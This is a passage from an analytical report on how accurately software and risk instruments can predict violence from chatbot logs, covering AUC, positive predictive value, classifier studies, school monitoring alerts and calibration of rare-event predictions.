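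A short time window alone does not guarantee accuracy. Mossman found average AUCs of 0.69 for predictions over three to seven days, 0.72 over one to six months and 0.67 over three to five years. Ogonah and colleagues likewise found no difference between shorter and longer follow-ups, although their shortest category was up to a year. Recent behaviour probably helps prediction most when an assessor can observe it directly and the outcome is similar and follows soon after. A chatbot reviewer may have a recent violent message, but can't see whether its author is pacing around the room or laughing with friends.

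### Why accuracy levels off

Much violence depends on events that come after the prediction. Monahan points out that a forecast based on situations requires two estimates: how likely the person is to be violent in a given situation, and how likely he is to encounter it. If a man has an 80% chance of hitting someone who insults him in a bar, and a 10% chance of meeting such a person this month, his risk from that source is 8%. An assessor can't work out who will be in the bar from information about the man's character, however complete.

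Victims' movements also affect whether a prediction appears correct. Monahan describes the case behind the *Tarasoff* lawsuit in California, in which a man told his therapist that he would kill a woman who had rejected him. He did nothing violent for two months, while she was away on holiday, and murdered her shortly after she came home. The prediction was right, but a check after six weeks would have recorded it as a false alarm.

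Chance limits the AUC even for an instrument that measures everyone's risk exactly. Suppose half of a group has a 10% risk of violence, the other half has a 30% risk, and chance determines who in each half becomes violent. Out of 200 people, 40 will become violent, 30 of them from the high-risk half. A perfect instrument would put everyone in the correct half, but its AUC would be only 0.66, because 70 high-risk people would not become violent and ten low-risk people would. To get a much higher AUC, researchers would need a group whose risks differ more widely.

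Circumstances also change after the assessment. Monahan cites a study of 327 men leaving Massachusetts prisons, in which 65% of those who found a satisfactory job within three months completed their parole, compared with 36% of the others. The jobs may not have caused the difference, since the men most likely to complete parole may also have been the most employable. Still, someone assessing the men at release could not have known who would be hired.

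Poor records are another explanation, but probably a weaker one than is often assumed. In the review by Ogonah and colleagues, 94% of the studies measured violence through crime records, which miss many assaults. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people become violent and that the records capture a random half of them. An instrument that ranked everyone perfectly would have a measured AUC of 0.94, and one with a true AUC of 0.75 would fall only to 0.72. Missing records would therefore explain little of the gap between 0.7 and 1. They would affect the PPV much more, cutting it to half its true value. The AUC could fall further if the police record some people's violence more readily than others'.

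The instruments also share most of their useful information. Nearly all of them include past violence, youth, substance abuse and antisocial behaviour. These factors tend to occur in the same people, so once an assessor knows two or three of them, the rest add little. In the Canadian police cases, five of the six groups of items did not improve the prediction of new violence once the researchers had accounted for the antisocial group.

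*The HCR-20 and violence risk assessment* (Silva, 2020) cites research in which random combinations of risk factors worked as well as the standard instruments. More information can even make predictions less accurate. Monahan describes an experiment in which psychologists predicted students' grades from either four facts or those four plus 18 others. The additional facts made them less accurate but more confident.

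Chat logs might ease only one of these limits, the overlap between risk factors, because they can contain information that a list of past offences doesn't, such as a named target or a planned date. They can't show whom a user will run into or whether he will find a job next month.

### What the HCR-20 is for

Silva, who worked at Ashworth, a secure hospital in England, thinks services rely far too much on the HCR-20. Health service commissioners in England require secure hospitals to assess patients and update the assessment every six months, even when a patient has no history of violence. He describes colleagues who spend dozens of hours on reports too long for anyone to read. He argues that the tool produces many more false positives than true positives, and that patients are detained longer and get less treatment as a result.

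He also argues that the tool distorts how hospitals learn from disasters. After a patient attacks someone, an inquiry can always find that staff filled in the form incorrectly or too late, while the assessment gets the credit if nobody is hurt. He contrasts this with suicide prevention, where English guidelines tell clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide.

Defenders of such tools can answer that Silva is judging the HCR-20 as a forecast when its main purpose is to guide prevention. Its developers' caution about cut-off scores supports this reading, as does the fact that its results include measures to reduce the risk. Steadman describes a similar change across the field since the 1970s, when judges wanted a yes or no on whether a man was dangerous. A clinician may now have to advise on how closely to supervise him.

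Prevention also makes an instrument look less accurate than it is. Suppose clinicians rate 100 patients as high risk, and 40 of them would attack someone without treatment or supervision. If treatment and supervision stop 20 of those patients, researchers will count only the other 20 as violent and report a PPV of 20% instead of 40%. Pham and colleagues make the same point about their study, since the authorities were probably managing many of the men closely.

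This defence is reasonable, but it needs its own evidence that hospitals using the tool have less violence. Silva reports that only one randomised trial had tested a tool of this type by 2020, and that it found no benefit. That trial tested a different tool, the START, and one negative trial does not settle whether the HCR-20 prevents violence. Still, the argument that it does rests mostly on plausibility.

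A description of how a patient might become violent is more useful to a nurse than the word "high" on a form. If a man with a violent past could be violent again when he is drunk, feels disrespected or stops taking his medication, the nurse has a list of things to watch and treat. Similarly, a police officer who receives a referral from a chatbot company can do more with the name of the intended victim than with a risk score. Silva sees little use in such descriptions of patients, and they are nearly worthless as forecasts, but he may go too far in dismissing them.

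## How well classifiers read conversation logs, and how far they could go

In tests, software labels explicit threats in text very well. Researchers have also tested how well it labels other signs of danger, but they have hardly tested whether it can predict what the writer will do.

### Plain threats in single messages

In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that the health technology company Verily built to find mental health crises in text. One of its categories is violence towards others. Real crisis messages are private, so the researchers had language models write 1,800 messages. Half described a crisis, and half were about routine matters such as appointments, insurance and lab results. Two clinicians labelled them all and agreed almost perfectly. The filter first classified each message as crisis or non-crisis,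 then sorted the crisis messages by type.

The filter correctly labelled 119 of the 120 messages that involved violence towards others, a sensitivity of 99.2%. It also gave that label to eight non-violent messages. These were 1.0% of the non-violent messages that reached the second step, which gives the reported specificity of 99.0%, and 0.5% of all non-violent messages in the test. Of the 127 messages the filter labelled as violent towards others, 119 were correct, a PPV of 93.7%.

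In this test set, one message in 15 was violent. If the rate were one in 10,000, a million messages would include 100 violent ones, and the filter would find 99 of them. It would also wrongly flag either 4,800 or 10,300 others, depending on which of the two false positive rates applies. The same filter would then have a PPV of 2% or 1%. Nelson and colleagues calculated that if one message in 200 described a crisis of any kind, 38% of the filter's flags would be right. They concluded that people would have to check its alerts.

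The test was also easy. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright, and the harmless ones, such as questions about insurance bills, were easy to tell from threats. The researchers then tried the filter on 794 messages written by people, half of which involved suicide or self-harm. Its false positive rate for crises rose from 0.8% to 14.1%. The rate for OpenAI's public moderation filter, tested for comparison, rose from 0.1% to 10.1%. Both rates rose because the harmless messages in the second test were harder to tell from the others, so a false positive rate from one test can be far too low for another.

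Role-play causes similar errors. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models on conversations between people and companion chatbots such as Replika. In one harmless conversation, a user and Replika acted out an abduction, and some models labelled it physical aggression. The worst model labelled 417 of 465 harmless conversations as harmful. But for 16 of the 20 models, more than a fifth of the conversations they labelled harmless were in fact harmful.

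A company could reduce some of these errors by labelling what the user is trying to do separately from what the text contains, as *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) proposes. Under its definitions, someone who asks a chatbot to write a defamatory message about a coworker shows harassing intent even if the chatbot refuses, but someone who asks for a summary of a forum thread full of harassment does not. This distinction would also help with a user who wants a news story about a massacre explained. It would help less with a man who writes that he will kill his brother, because the label records an attempt visible in the text, and the text may not show whether he means it.

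### Real conversations

Tests on real conversations are more informative than tests on invented ones, but they are rare. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs most of the authors. They looked for suicidal thoughts and self-injury, not violence towards others.

Clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing how the software had labelled them, and found six true cases. A language model assessed each conversation four times, and the researchers counted a conversation as flagged if at least three of the four assessments were positive. The model flagged all six true cases and five of the 594 others, which gives a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 99.2% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 55%.

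With only six cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 54%. The positive predictive value is good mainly because one conversation in 100 was a true case, a rate that is unsurprising for a mental health chatbot.

Slingshot AI used the language model to audit the safety classifier in its product, Ash. Across the 20,000 conversations, the classifier missed 80 that clinicians later confirmed as true cases. It caught 456 that the language model also flagged. If all 456 were true cases, the classifier found about 85% of the cases.

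*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test for violence. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm from using chatbots. Using the three preceding messages as context, a language model scored the messages from 0 to 10 on each of 28 labels, including whether the user expressed violent thoughts about others. For the violent-thoughts label, the researchers counted only scores of 9 or 10 to limit false positives.

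Their general check of the labels used only 20 messages per label, ten the model had flagged and ten chosen at random, which is too few to measure accuracy. If six of the ten flags were correct, the true share of correct flags could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. The ten random messages would almost certainly include none of the violent ones the model had missed.

Because violent thoughts are a sensitive subject, two of the researchers also read all 133 messages that the model had flagged as containing them. They confirmed 82, a PPV of 62%. For suicidal thoughts, the PPV was 85% (69 of 81). Violent thoughts may be harder to identify because people role-play violence more often than suicide. The researchers had revised their instructions many times to help the model recognise role-play.

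If users wrote about half of the messages, the 51 mistakes amount to a false positive rate of under 0.03%, much lower than in either of the other tests. But these 19 people were in severe distress, and some believed that an AI company had wronged them. In a group that expressed violent thoughts a tenth as often, the same error rates would give a PPV of about 14%. Nobody read the messages that the model didn't flag, so we don't know how many violent ones it missed.

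People also disagree about how dangerous a message is, which limits how well anyone can measure the software's accuracy. *K-Bench* (2026) compared software with clinicians at rating the severity of risk in mental health conversations. Two clinicians gave the same rating for suicide risk 66% of the time and for domestic violence 81% of the time. The software matched the clinicians' agreed rating 78% and 82% of the time. This suggests that software is about as good as trained people at this kind of reading. It doesn't show that software is better, because a rating that several people have agreed on is easier to match than one person's opinion.

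### Two models with the same F1 score

Many tests of software report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity. This score can leave out most of the false alarms.

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulated 51 days at a company where a few employees were a threat, for instance by stealing files, but none was violent. Ten language models first picked out employees who looked suspicious, then investigated each one and gave a verdict. In their verdicts on the scored cases, two of the models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, each identified both guilty employees and wrongly accused one innocent employee, which gave them a sensitivity of 100%, a PPV of 67% and an F1 score of 0.80.

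The difference was in the first stage. Before anyone had done anything wrong, DeepSeek flagged one of 48 innocent employees (2.1%), while Llama flagged 39 (81.3%). Llama's later investigation cleared nearly everyone it had wrongly flagged, so its F1 score did not drop. Flynt calls this a review system rather than a detection system.

A chatbot company could produce the same result by having its staff read almost everyone's conversations and then refer only the worst cases to the police. Its referrals might be accurate, but the reading would take an enormous amount of labour and be an enormous invasion of privacy. Even the better model's 2.1% would be about 25 million of ChatGPT's weekly users.

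In this simulation, an attacker tricked the innocent employee over the phone and then logged into his account. Eight of the ten models connected the call to the login but still flagged him as the culprit, even though the login came from an unfamiliar device while he was working normally on his own device. A chatbot's software could similarly mistake a woman who describes her husband's threats for the person making them.

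### Reading across messages and conversations

Most of these errors come from judging text with too little context. One Ash user had invented a colour code for levels of danger, in which black meant thinking intensely about self-harm or suicide and red meant being about to act. Ash's safety classifier did not respond when the user later mentioned only the colours and symbols, although anyone who remembered the explanation would have understood them.

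*In their own words*, a set of case studies of teenagers' phone messages from before they went to hospital for suicide risk, found the same limit. Current language tools worked well for clear warning signs in a single entry but were ineffective for problems that became apparent only over many entries, such as a falling-out with friends.

In Flynt's simulation, one employee copied files on one day, compressed them on another and moved them out on a third. Software that checked one week at a time could detect only some of these steps if they fell in different weeks. All ten models reconstructed the three steps when given the employee's full timeline.

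*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry context from one conversation to another. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier messages that may matter in rare, high-risk situations, and ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations. If a user writes that he wants to hurt his former wife and a week later asks how to find out where someone lives, a note about the first message could help ChatGPT recognize the possible danger in the second. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says it uses them only for serious safety concerns.

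In OpenAI's tests, safe replies in cases of harm to others became 16% more common within long conversations and 52% more common across separate ones. For suicide and self-harm, the gains were 50% and 39%. These figures measure how often ChatGPT gave the intended reply in conversations that OpenAI had designed to look dangerous, not how often it identified a dangerous person.

The difference between replying safely and detecting dangerous users matters because a chatbot can do the first without the second. If it refused to look up home addresses for anyone, for example, every dangerous user who asked for one would get a safe reply. Ash's classifier missed 80 true cases, but the chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them.

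OpenAI also didn't publish the starting rate of safe replies. If the 52% is a relative gain, that rate might have risen from 60% to 91% or from 20% to 30%. OpenAI didn't publish a false alarm rate either. It found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries rarely make a normal chat worse, but it is little evidence of how often they are wrong about someone.

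Raters gave the summaries an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. An error in a note could do more damage than an error about a single message, because it affects how later messages are read. If a note records a novelist's plot as his plan, his harmless question about a school's opening hours will look more suspicious the next week.

More context should still reduce false alarms overall, since it can show, for example, that a user has written twelve chapters of a novel. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes fraud-detection software that keeps a running summary of each conversation. It wrongly flagged 2.7% of ordinary conversations and five of 76 harmless ones that resembled the start of a scam (6.6%). Those results are useful for fraud, where a false alarm may only produce a warning on the screen, but at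 either rate a company with a billion users would wrongly flag tens of millions of them.

### Language models as risk assessors

A few researchers have asked language models to rate how dangerous a person is, as clinicians do. In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, Farber (2025) had three criminologists and the 2024 versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini assess ten fictional offenders using the HCR-20 framework. The models were not given the HCR-20 manual. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models rated the offenders' risk at 3.4 on average, compared with 2.8 for the criminologists.

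The models' assessments agreed with one another more than the criminologists' did. The models put more weight on the offender's history and recommended stricter management, while the criminologists put more weight on recent improvement. If the models assessed chatbot users the same way, they would produce more false alarms.

The offenders were invented, so there are no outcomes to show which group was right. Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, because three models that gave every offender a 3 would agree perfectly, but their scores would be useless for telling offenders apart.

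*Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment* (Acklin, Topping and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4o with two trained human coders in applying the TRAP-18, a list of 18 warning signs for terrorist attacks by individuals. The comparison can show whether ChatGPT-4o applies the list as human coders do, but not whether the people it rates highly will attack.

### Alerts in schools and on Facebook

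Schools and social media companies have used similar software on real people for years. Thousands of American school districts use programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs that they may hurt themselves or others. The vendors don't publish their false alarm rates, so the best figures come from districts that kept their own records.

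Lurye (2025) obtained such records from Lawrence, Kansas, for the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. Officials also say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

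The remaining third is not a PPV for violence, because Gaggle also looks for nudity, self-harm and other problems, and an alert counted as an issue if officials thought it deserved attention. Nobody checked whether the pupil would have hurt anyone. The PPV for later violence must be far lower, but it can't be calculated from these records.

In one year, the monitoring software Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils in a Vancouver, Washington, school district, about 10% of the total. At the district's arts school, the share was about one in four, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. One pupil there had to go to the principal's office over a short story with mildly violent imagery.

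School staff can still find such alerts useful. A counsellor in the Vancouver district said they gave her a chance to meet pupils she did not know. This is a reasonable defence as long as the only result is a conversation. In Tennessee, however, the software correctly detected violent words when a 13-year-old girl joked about killing Mexicans in a chat with friends, and police arrested her within hours. Her mother says that officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment".

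Alerts led to more intrusive action in Polk County, Florida, where nearly 500 over four years resulted in 72 involuntary hospitalisations for psychiatric examination, or about one for every seven alerts. Someone took those alerts very seriously, but a decision to examine a child is not evidence that the child was in danger.

Facebook faced the problem earlier, when it built software to detect suicide risk in posts. According to a company account, *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018), the first version flagged too many harmless posts to be useful to reviewers. Words like "kill" and "die" are common in jokes and complaints, and a pupil with too much homework may write that he wants to kill himself.

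Facebook's engineers had been training the software on posts that expressed suicidal thoughts and on ordinary posts. It improved when they replaced the ordinary posts with ones that users had reported as worrying but reviewers had judged harmless. The software then had to learn to distinguish posts that expressed suicidal thoughts from posts that only seemed to. OpenAI and Anthropic could do the same with the conversations their reviewers dismiss. But Facebook's reviewers decided which posts were harmless by reading them, so the software learned to reproduce their judgments, including any mistakes.

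Facebook's software also examined the comments under a post, because friends who think someone is in immediate danger ask where he is. Chatbot companies lack this evidence because nobody else is present when a user talks to a chatbot like ChatGPT.

By September 2018 the software had led to more than 1,000 "wellness checks", in which police or other emergency workers visit someone to see if they are safe. MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) put the number at 3,500 two months later. Facebook would not say how many were real emergencies, although it could have learned a good deal by asking the emergency workers. OpenAI has so far not disclosed the results of its 200 referrals either.

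### Whether richer data and stronger models would help

Several of the models in these tests are already out of date, and newer ones should be better at recognising role-play, slang and codes. Whether they will also predict violence better depends on how much information about future violence a conversation contains.

There are good reasons to expect chat logs to improve prediction somewhat. Several people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied had sent tens of thousands of messages within months, and few therapists learn so much about a patient. People also tell chatbots things they would hide from an assessor who could have them detained. A user might state a plan, which an instrument like the VRAG-R cannot record.

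Software could also compare a user's new messages with his earlier ones. Many people complain about a manager every week for years. If one of them stops complaining and starts asking when the manager leaves the office, that change is more informative than anything he wrote before.

If a current instrument has an AUC of 0.70 and the chat log provides a second, independent signal of equal strength, the combined AUC would be 0.77 under the two-curve model used earlier. A third such signal would raise it to 0.82, and reaching 0.95 would take ten in total. In practice the gains would be smaller because the signals would overlap. For example, a man with a violent record is also more likely to write violent messages.

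*Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, 2023) tested whether richer data improves predictions of suicide attempts, using records of 25.8 million visits by three million patients. The researchers started with a fairly simple statistical model that had about 100 predictors, then gave several more complex models about 1,500 predictors, which covered the timing and frequency of diagnoses, prescriptions and visits over the previous five years.

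Using fifteen times as many predictors made almost no difference to how well the models predicted suicide attempts within 90 days of a visit to a mental health specialist. All the models had AUCs of at least 0.846. The simple model had 0.848, and the best combination of complex models had the highest, 0.858. When the 1% of visits with the highest scores were flagged, the PPV was 10.4% for the simple model and 11.1% for the combination, and the sensitivity was 16% and 18%.

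These researchers also had far more cases to learn from than a chatbot company will have. About 98,000 of the specialist visits were followed by an attempt within 90 days.

The comparison is imperfect because the extra predictors were more detailed versions of the same medical records, whereas a conversation contains a different kind of information. Yang, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization*, came closer to testing whether a different kind of information helps. They used software to extract facts such as isolation, debt and housing problems from clinicians' notes on American veterans. Adding these facts, along with demographic data and social factors from the coded records, raised the AUC of their best model from 0.611 to 0.640.

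A stronger model helped more than the added facts did. With the same full set of predictors, the newer model had an AUC of 0.640, compared with 0.587 for an older combination of methods. Even then, only 1.6% of the patients ranked in the top 5% for risk died by suicide within 180 days. The study's exact figures need some caution, because it also reports that the top 10% included 79% of the deaths, which would require an AUC of at least 0.71 rather than 0.640.

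Stronger models can raise a poor AUC somewhat, but neither study found an improvement large enough to make rare events predictable. A chat log might be more predictive than a medical record when the user states a plan, but many attackers will not state one.

The man who murdered worshippers at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018 deliberately avoided attention. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* applies the TRAP-18 to him in hindsight and finds six of the eight warning behaviours that tend to come shortly before an attack, though they were hidden at the time. Hindsight probably makes such signs easier to find, but even a perfect text classifier could not have detected behaviour that he kept out of the text.

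Better detection may also make logs less informative. As news of referrals spreads, people planning violence could switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company can read the conversation. People who are joking or venting have less reason to switch. A larger share of the remaining alarming messages could then be harmless, which would lower the PPV even as the software improved.

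Some of the missing facts do not yet exist when the user is typing. One person in the study by Moore and colleagues believed that OpenAI was committing genocide and wrote of having to kill its employees, then died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot. A classifier could have correctly labelled those messages as violent thoughts and still been wrong about who would be hurt.

### Estimates for content, intention and later violence

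The table below gives plausible accuracy ranges for the three things a company might mean by detection. The numbers are reasoned estimates, not measurements. The lower end of each range is roughly what software could do now with only a chat log, and the upper end assumes much better models and data. The sensitivities come from the two-curve model.

| What is detected | Among whom, and assumed base rate | AUC | Specificity chosen | Sensitivity | PPV |
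|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent content: a threat or plan in the text | All users in a week, 1 in 2,000 | 0.99 to 0.999 | 99.9% | 58% to 90% | 22% to 31% |
| Present intention to harm someone | People who have written a threat, 1 in 10 | 0.70 to 0.85 | 95% | 18% to 43% | 29% to 49% |
| Serious violence within a year | People who have written a threat, 1 in 200 | 0.65 to 0.80 | 95% | 14% to 32% | 1% to 3% |

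The range for violent content comes from Verily's filter, whose results correspond to an AUC of about 0.99 on messages that people wrote and more than 0.999 on invented ones. The base rate is the earlier assumption that 0.05% of users write something threatening in a given week. Most flags would still be wrong, but a reviewer could correct many of them by reading the conversation, since any threatening content would be in the text.

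The figures for intention are the least certain, because nobody can observe it. School staff in Virginia judged about 30% of pupils' threats to be serious. The figure of one in ten used here is lower, on the guess that people are less often serious when they write to a chatbot. The upper AUC of 0.85 is roughly what the Virginia teams achieved in predicting which pupils would try to carry out a threat. They could interview the pupil, so software that has only the text will probably do worse.

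For later violence, the lower AUC is close to the 0.67 that clinicians averaged in the early studies. The upper AUC is slightly below what three independent signals would give if each were as strong as a current instrument. The base rate lies between two yearly rates of serious violent charges in Washington State: one in 3,100 for people with only an infraction and one in 63 for people with a violent misdemeanour charge.

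That base rate could easily be wrong by a factor of four. If one in 50 people who write a threat committed serious violence within a year, the PPV would be between 5% and 12%. If the outcome were homicide alone, the PPV would probably be well under 1%.

Raising the AUC from 0.65 to 0.80 would multiply the PPV by about 2.4. That would be a major advance after fifty years of slow progress, but a police officer might still raise the PPV more by checking the person's criminal record.

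## Calibration, and how to check accuracy when outcomes are rare

Software can rank users perfectly and still give them the wrong probabilities. Suppose it scores 1,000 users, ten of whom will attack someone within a year. It gives the ten attackers 60% and everybody else 50%. Every attacker scores higher than every harmless user, so the AUC is 1. But if the scores were true probabilities, about 501 users would attack someone, instead of ten.

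Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the people given a 10% chance of committing violence, about 10% should go on to commit it. A well-calibrated score can be useless for ranking. If 10 of 1,000 users went on to commit violence, software that gave every user a score of 1% would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUC would be 0.5.

A company that only wants to flag its highest-scoring users needs only a good ranking. In the example, a threshold of 55% would flag all ten attackers and nobody else. Calibration matters once somebody treats the score as a probability. A police officer might drive to a house immediately for a 50% chance of violence but start with a phone call for a 0.5% chance.

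### Correcting for a changed base rate

Scores are often miscalibrated because of how developers train the program. When true cases are very rare, a program can be right almost every time by labeling everything harmless, so developers often rebalance the training data until about half of the examples are true cases. The program then learns to estimate probabilities as if half of all users were dangerous.

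The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the correction:

corrected odds = stated odds × (real prior odds / training prior odds)

Suppose a model trained on data in which half the users are true cases gives a new user a 90% probability of being one, which is odds of 9 to 1. The prior odds in training were 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio of what the user wrote is 9. If one user in 10,000 is a true case, the real prior odds are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying these by 9 gives corrected odds of 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%.

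| Score from a model trained on half positives | Corrected, if 1 user in 10,000 is a true case | Corrected, if 1 in a million is |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 90% | 0.09% | 0.0009% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 99.99% | 50% | 1% |

The correction doesn't change how users are ranked, so it cannot improve the AUC. It also assumes that the scores were well calibrated on the training data, and that the harmless examples there resemble the harmless users whose chats the software will score. If a developer took the harmless examples from chats about recipes, the model will score thriller writers too high. The false positive rate of Verily's crisis filter rose from 0.8% to 14.1% when researchers tested it on harder messages. If the sensitivity stayed the same, a change of that size would divide the likelihood ratio, and so the corrected odds, by about 18.

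Models built from the chats of known attackers need a similar correction. If a company compares the chats of all its known attackers with those of a sample of one in every million other users, it should count each user in the sample a million times. Otherwise attackers will make up far too large a share of the data, and the model will overestimate everyone's risk.

### What a review of suicide models found

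Suicide is also rare, and researchers who predict it often neglect calibration. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 167 statistical models and 29 external validations, which are tests of a model on new data. The original studies reported the C index, which is equivalent to the AUC for yes-or-no outcomes, for 88% of the models but checked calibration for only 9%. Nine of the 29 external validations checked it.

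Developers rebalanced the data for 41 of the models but corrected the resulting probabilities for only one. Seyedsalehi and colleagues warn that rebalancing makes models strongly overestimate risk without ranking people any better. In one study, each person who died by suicide counted 124 times as much as each person who did not. By the formula above, a score of 50% from such a model corresponds to a real risk of about 0.8%.

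Some models that were well calibrated for most patients were poorly calibrated for those with the highest scores. One pair, which predicted suicide within 90 days of a medical visit, overestimated the risk two- to fourfold among the highest-scoring 0.5% of patients. Such errors are particularly serious for a chatbot company, because the users it refers to the police will all come from a much smaller fraction than the top 0.5%.

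The reviewers rated every development study and 27 of the 29 external validations at high risk of bias, meaning flaws in the design or analysis could have distorted the results. The most common flaws were failing to assess calibration properly, having too few cases and mishandling missing data. Some studies also used patients' records right up to the suicide attempt, which is impossible in practice because nobody knows in advance when an attempt will happen. A company would make the same mistake if it tested its software on an attacker's chats from the last week before the attack.

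Still, Seyedsalehi and colleagues reject blanket pessimism about predicting suicide. They found five models that ranked patients well and had adequate calibration on new data. Recalibration improved the predicted probabilities of some others. Poor calibration can therefore often be fixed if outcome data are available.

### Whether a group rate applies to one person

Suppose a score is well calibrated, and 35% of the people who receive it become violent. In 2007 the psychologists Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued that this figure means very little for the individual being assessed. Their argument started a long dispute about instruments such as the VRAG.

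Hart, Michie and Cooke used the VRAG's own data. Of the 116 men in the fifth of its nine risk categories, 41 (35%) had committed another violent offence. With a sample that size, the true rate for such men could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 44%, which they accepted as the margin of error for the group. For an individual, they put a sample size of one into the same formula and got a range of 3% to 91%. They concluded that the margins of error for individuals made the results "virtually meaningless".

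Hanson and Howard replied in 2010 that a very wide interval is inevitable when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a man becomes violent. If his risk is 35%, neither outcome is unlikely enough to rule out, so a 95% interval for what he will do must include both. The same is true for any risk between 5% and 95%, however good the instrument is, so the interval's width can't distinguish a good instrument from a bad one.

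Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, went further and argued that the individual intervals were mathematically invalid. The formula is for a proportion observed in a real sample, and the number of reoffenders in a sample of one man must be 0 or 1, not 0.35. Even when the count is 0 or 1, the formula fails for such a small sample. If the true risk is 20%, the supposed 95% interval contains it only 80% of the time.

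Their main objection is that this kind of data cannot show how individual risks differ within a group. They imagine two populations in which 60% of people reoffend. In one, everyone has a 60% risk, while in the other, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the rest never will. If a researcher picks two people at random from either population, the chance that both reoffend is 36%, the chance that exactly one does is 48%, and the chance that neither does is 16%. Sampling two million people would not distinguish the populations either. The researcher would have to observe the same people repeatedly, which is feasible for migraines but neither possible nor desirable for serious violence.

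Imrey and Dawid distinguish an *individual* risk, which would belong to one person alone, from an *individualized* risk, which is the rate among people who share that person's known characteristics. Instruments provide only individualized risks. If courts required a narrow margin of error for individual risk, they would have to reject clinicians' judgements too, because no method can provide such a margin.

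Group rates are meaningful for individuals, even when no one can predict what a particular person will do. Imrey and Dawid point out that if someone had a 50% chance of attempting murder next week, the authorities would at least consider protecting the intended victim. Insurers set premiums from group rates without knowing which drivers will crash.

The critics are right that group rates can be imprecise when the groups are small. All nine men in the VRAG's highest category reoffended, but with so few men, the true rate could plausibly have been as low as 70%. More data or a better analysis can narrow such ranges. Imrey and Dawid used the trend across all nine categories to separate five levels of risk, where Hart, Michie and Cooke had found three.

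Some objections to risk assessment instruments do not depend on a margin of error for individuals. Two instruments can put the same man in groups with different rates, and a rate from one population may be wrong for another. An assessor may know something important that the instrument leaves out, such as a physical disability that makes violence almost impossible. People can also object on moral grounds to restricting a man's freedom because of what others like him have done.

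If a company knew that one in 50 users with similar chats had gone on to attack someone, it could reasonably tell the police that a new user's risk was about 2%, given only the chat. But no company appears to know what fraction of such users go on to attack someone.

### Why companies can't read accuracy off their records

A company usually learns that it missed someone only if a killing becomes news, the police release a name, and an employee finds the account, as happened with Van Rootselaar's second account. If a man beats his wife and no newspaper reports it, the company will probably never record him as a miss. A company that counted only known misses would overestimate the software's sensitivity, and the misses it counted would be mostly famous cases.

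Police visits that prevent attacks make correct predictions look wrong, as treatment can for high-risk patients, and the records can't show how many attacks were prevented. Suppose a company refers 200 users to the police. If 20 of them would otherwise attack someone and the visits stop 15, five attacks remain. If only six would otherwise attack someone and the visits stop one, five attacks also remain. The actual positive predictive value is 10% in the first case and 3% in the second, but the records are identical, and the value calculated from them is 2.5% in both.

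When no attack follows a referral, people can easily interpret that to fit their own views. The company can say the referral prevented an attack, and its critics can call it a false alarm. No one can prove either side wrong from the company's records alone.

An arrest doesn't prove that a prediction was correct, because prosecutors can charge someone for the words alone, as they did in the Florida sheriff's case. A company that counted such arrests as correct predictions would partly be measuring how often the police agree that a message is alarming.

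Banning a user can hide the outcome, because he may move to another company's chatbot or to a model on his own computer. The company that banned him then can't see what he does next, just when that would be most useful to know.

### How many cases a test needs

Even if a company could learn every outcome, it would need to follow a great many people. The number of true cases needed to measure sensitivity is approximately

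n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d²

where s is the expected sensitivity, d is the acceptable error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within ten percentage points, a researcher needs 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01, or about 62 true cases. To measure it to within five points takes 246.

If one user in 100,000 commits the act within a year, 62 cases require following about 6.2 million users for that year.

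| Users who will commit the act within a year | Users to follow for an error of 10 points | For an error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 62,000 | 246,000 |
| 1 in 15,000 (homicide, at the American rate) | 930,000 | 3.7 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6.2 million | 25 million |
| 1 in a million | 62 million | 246 million |

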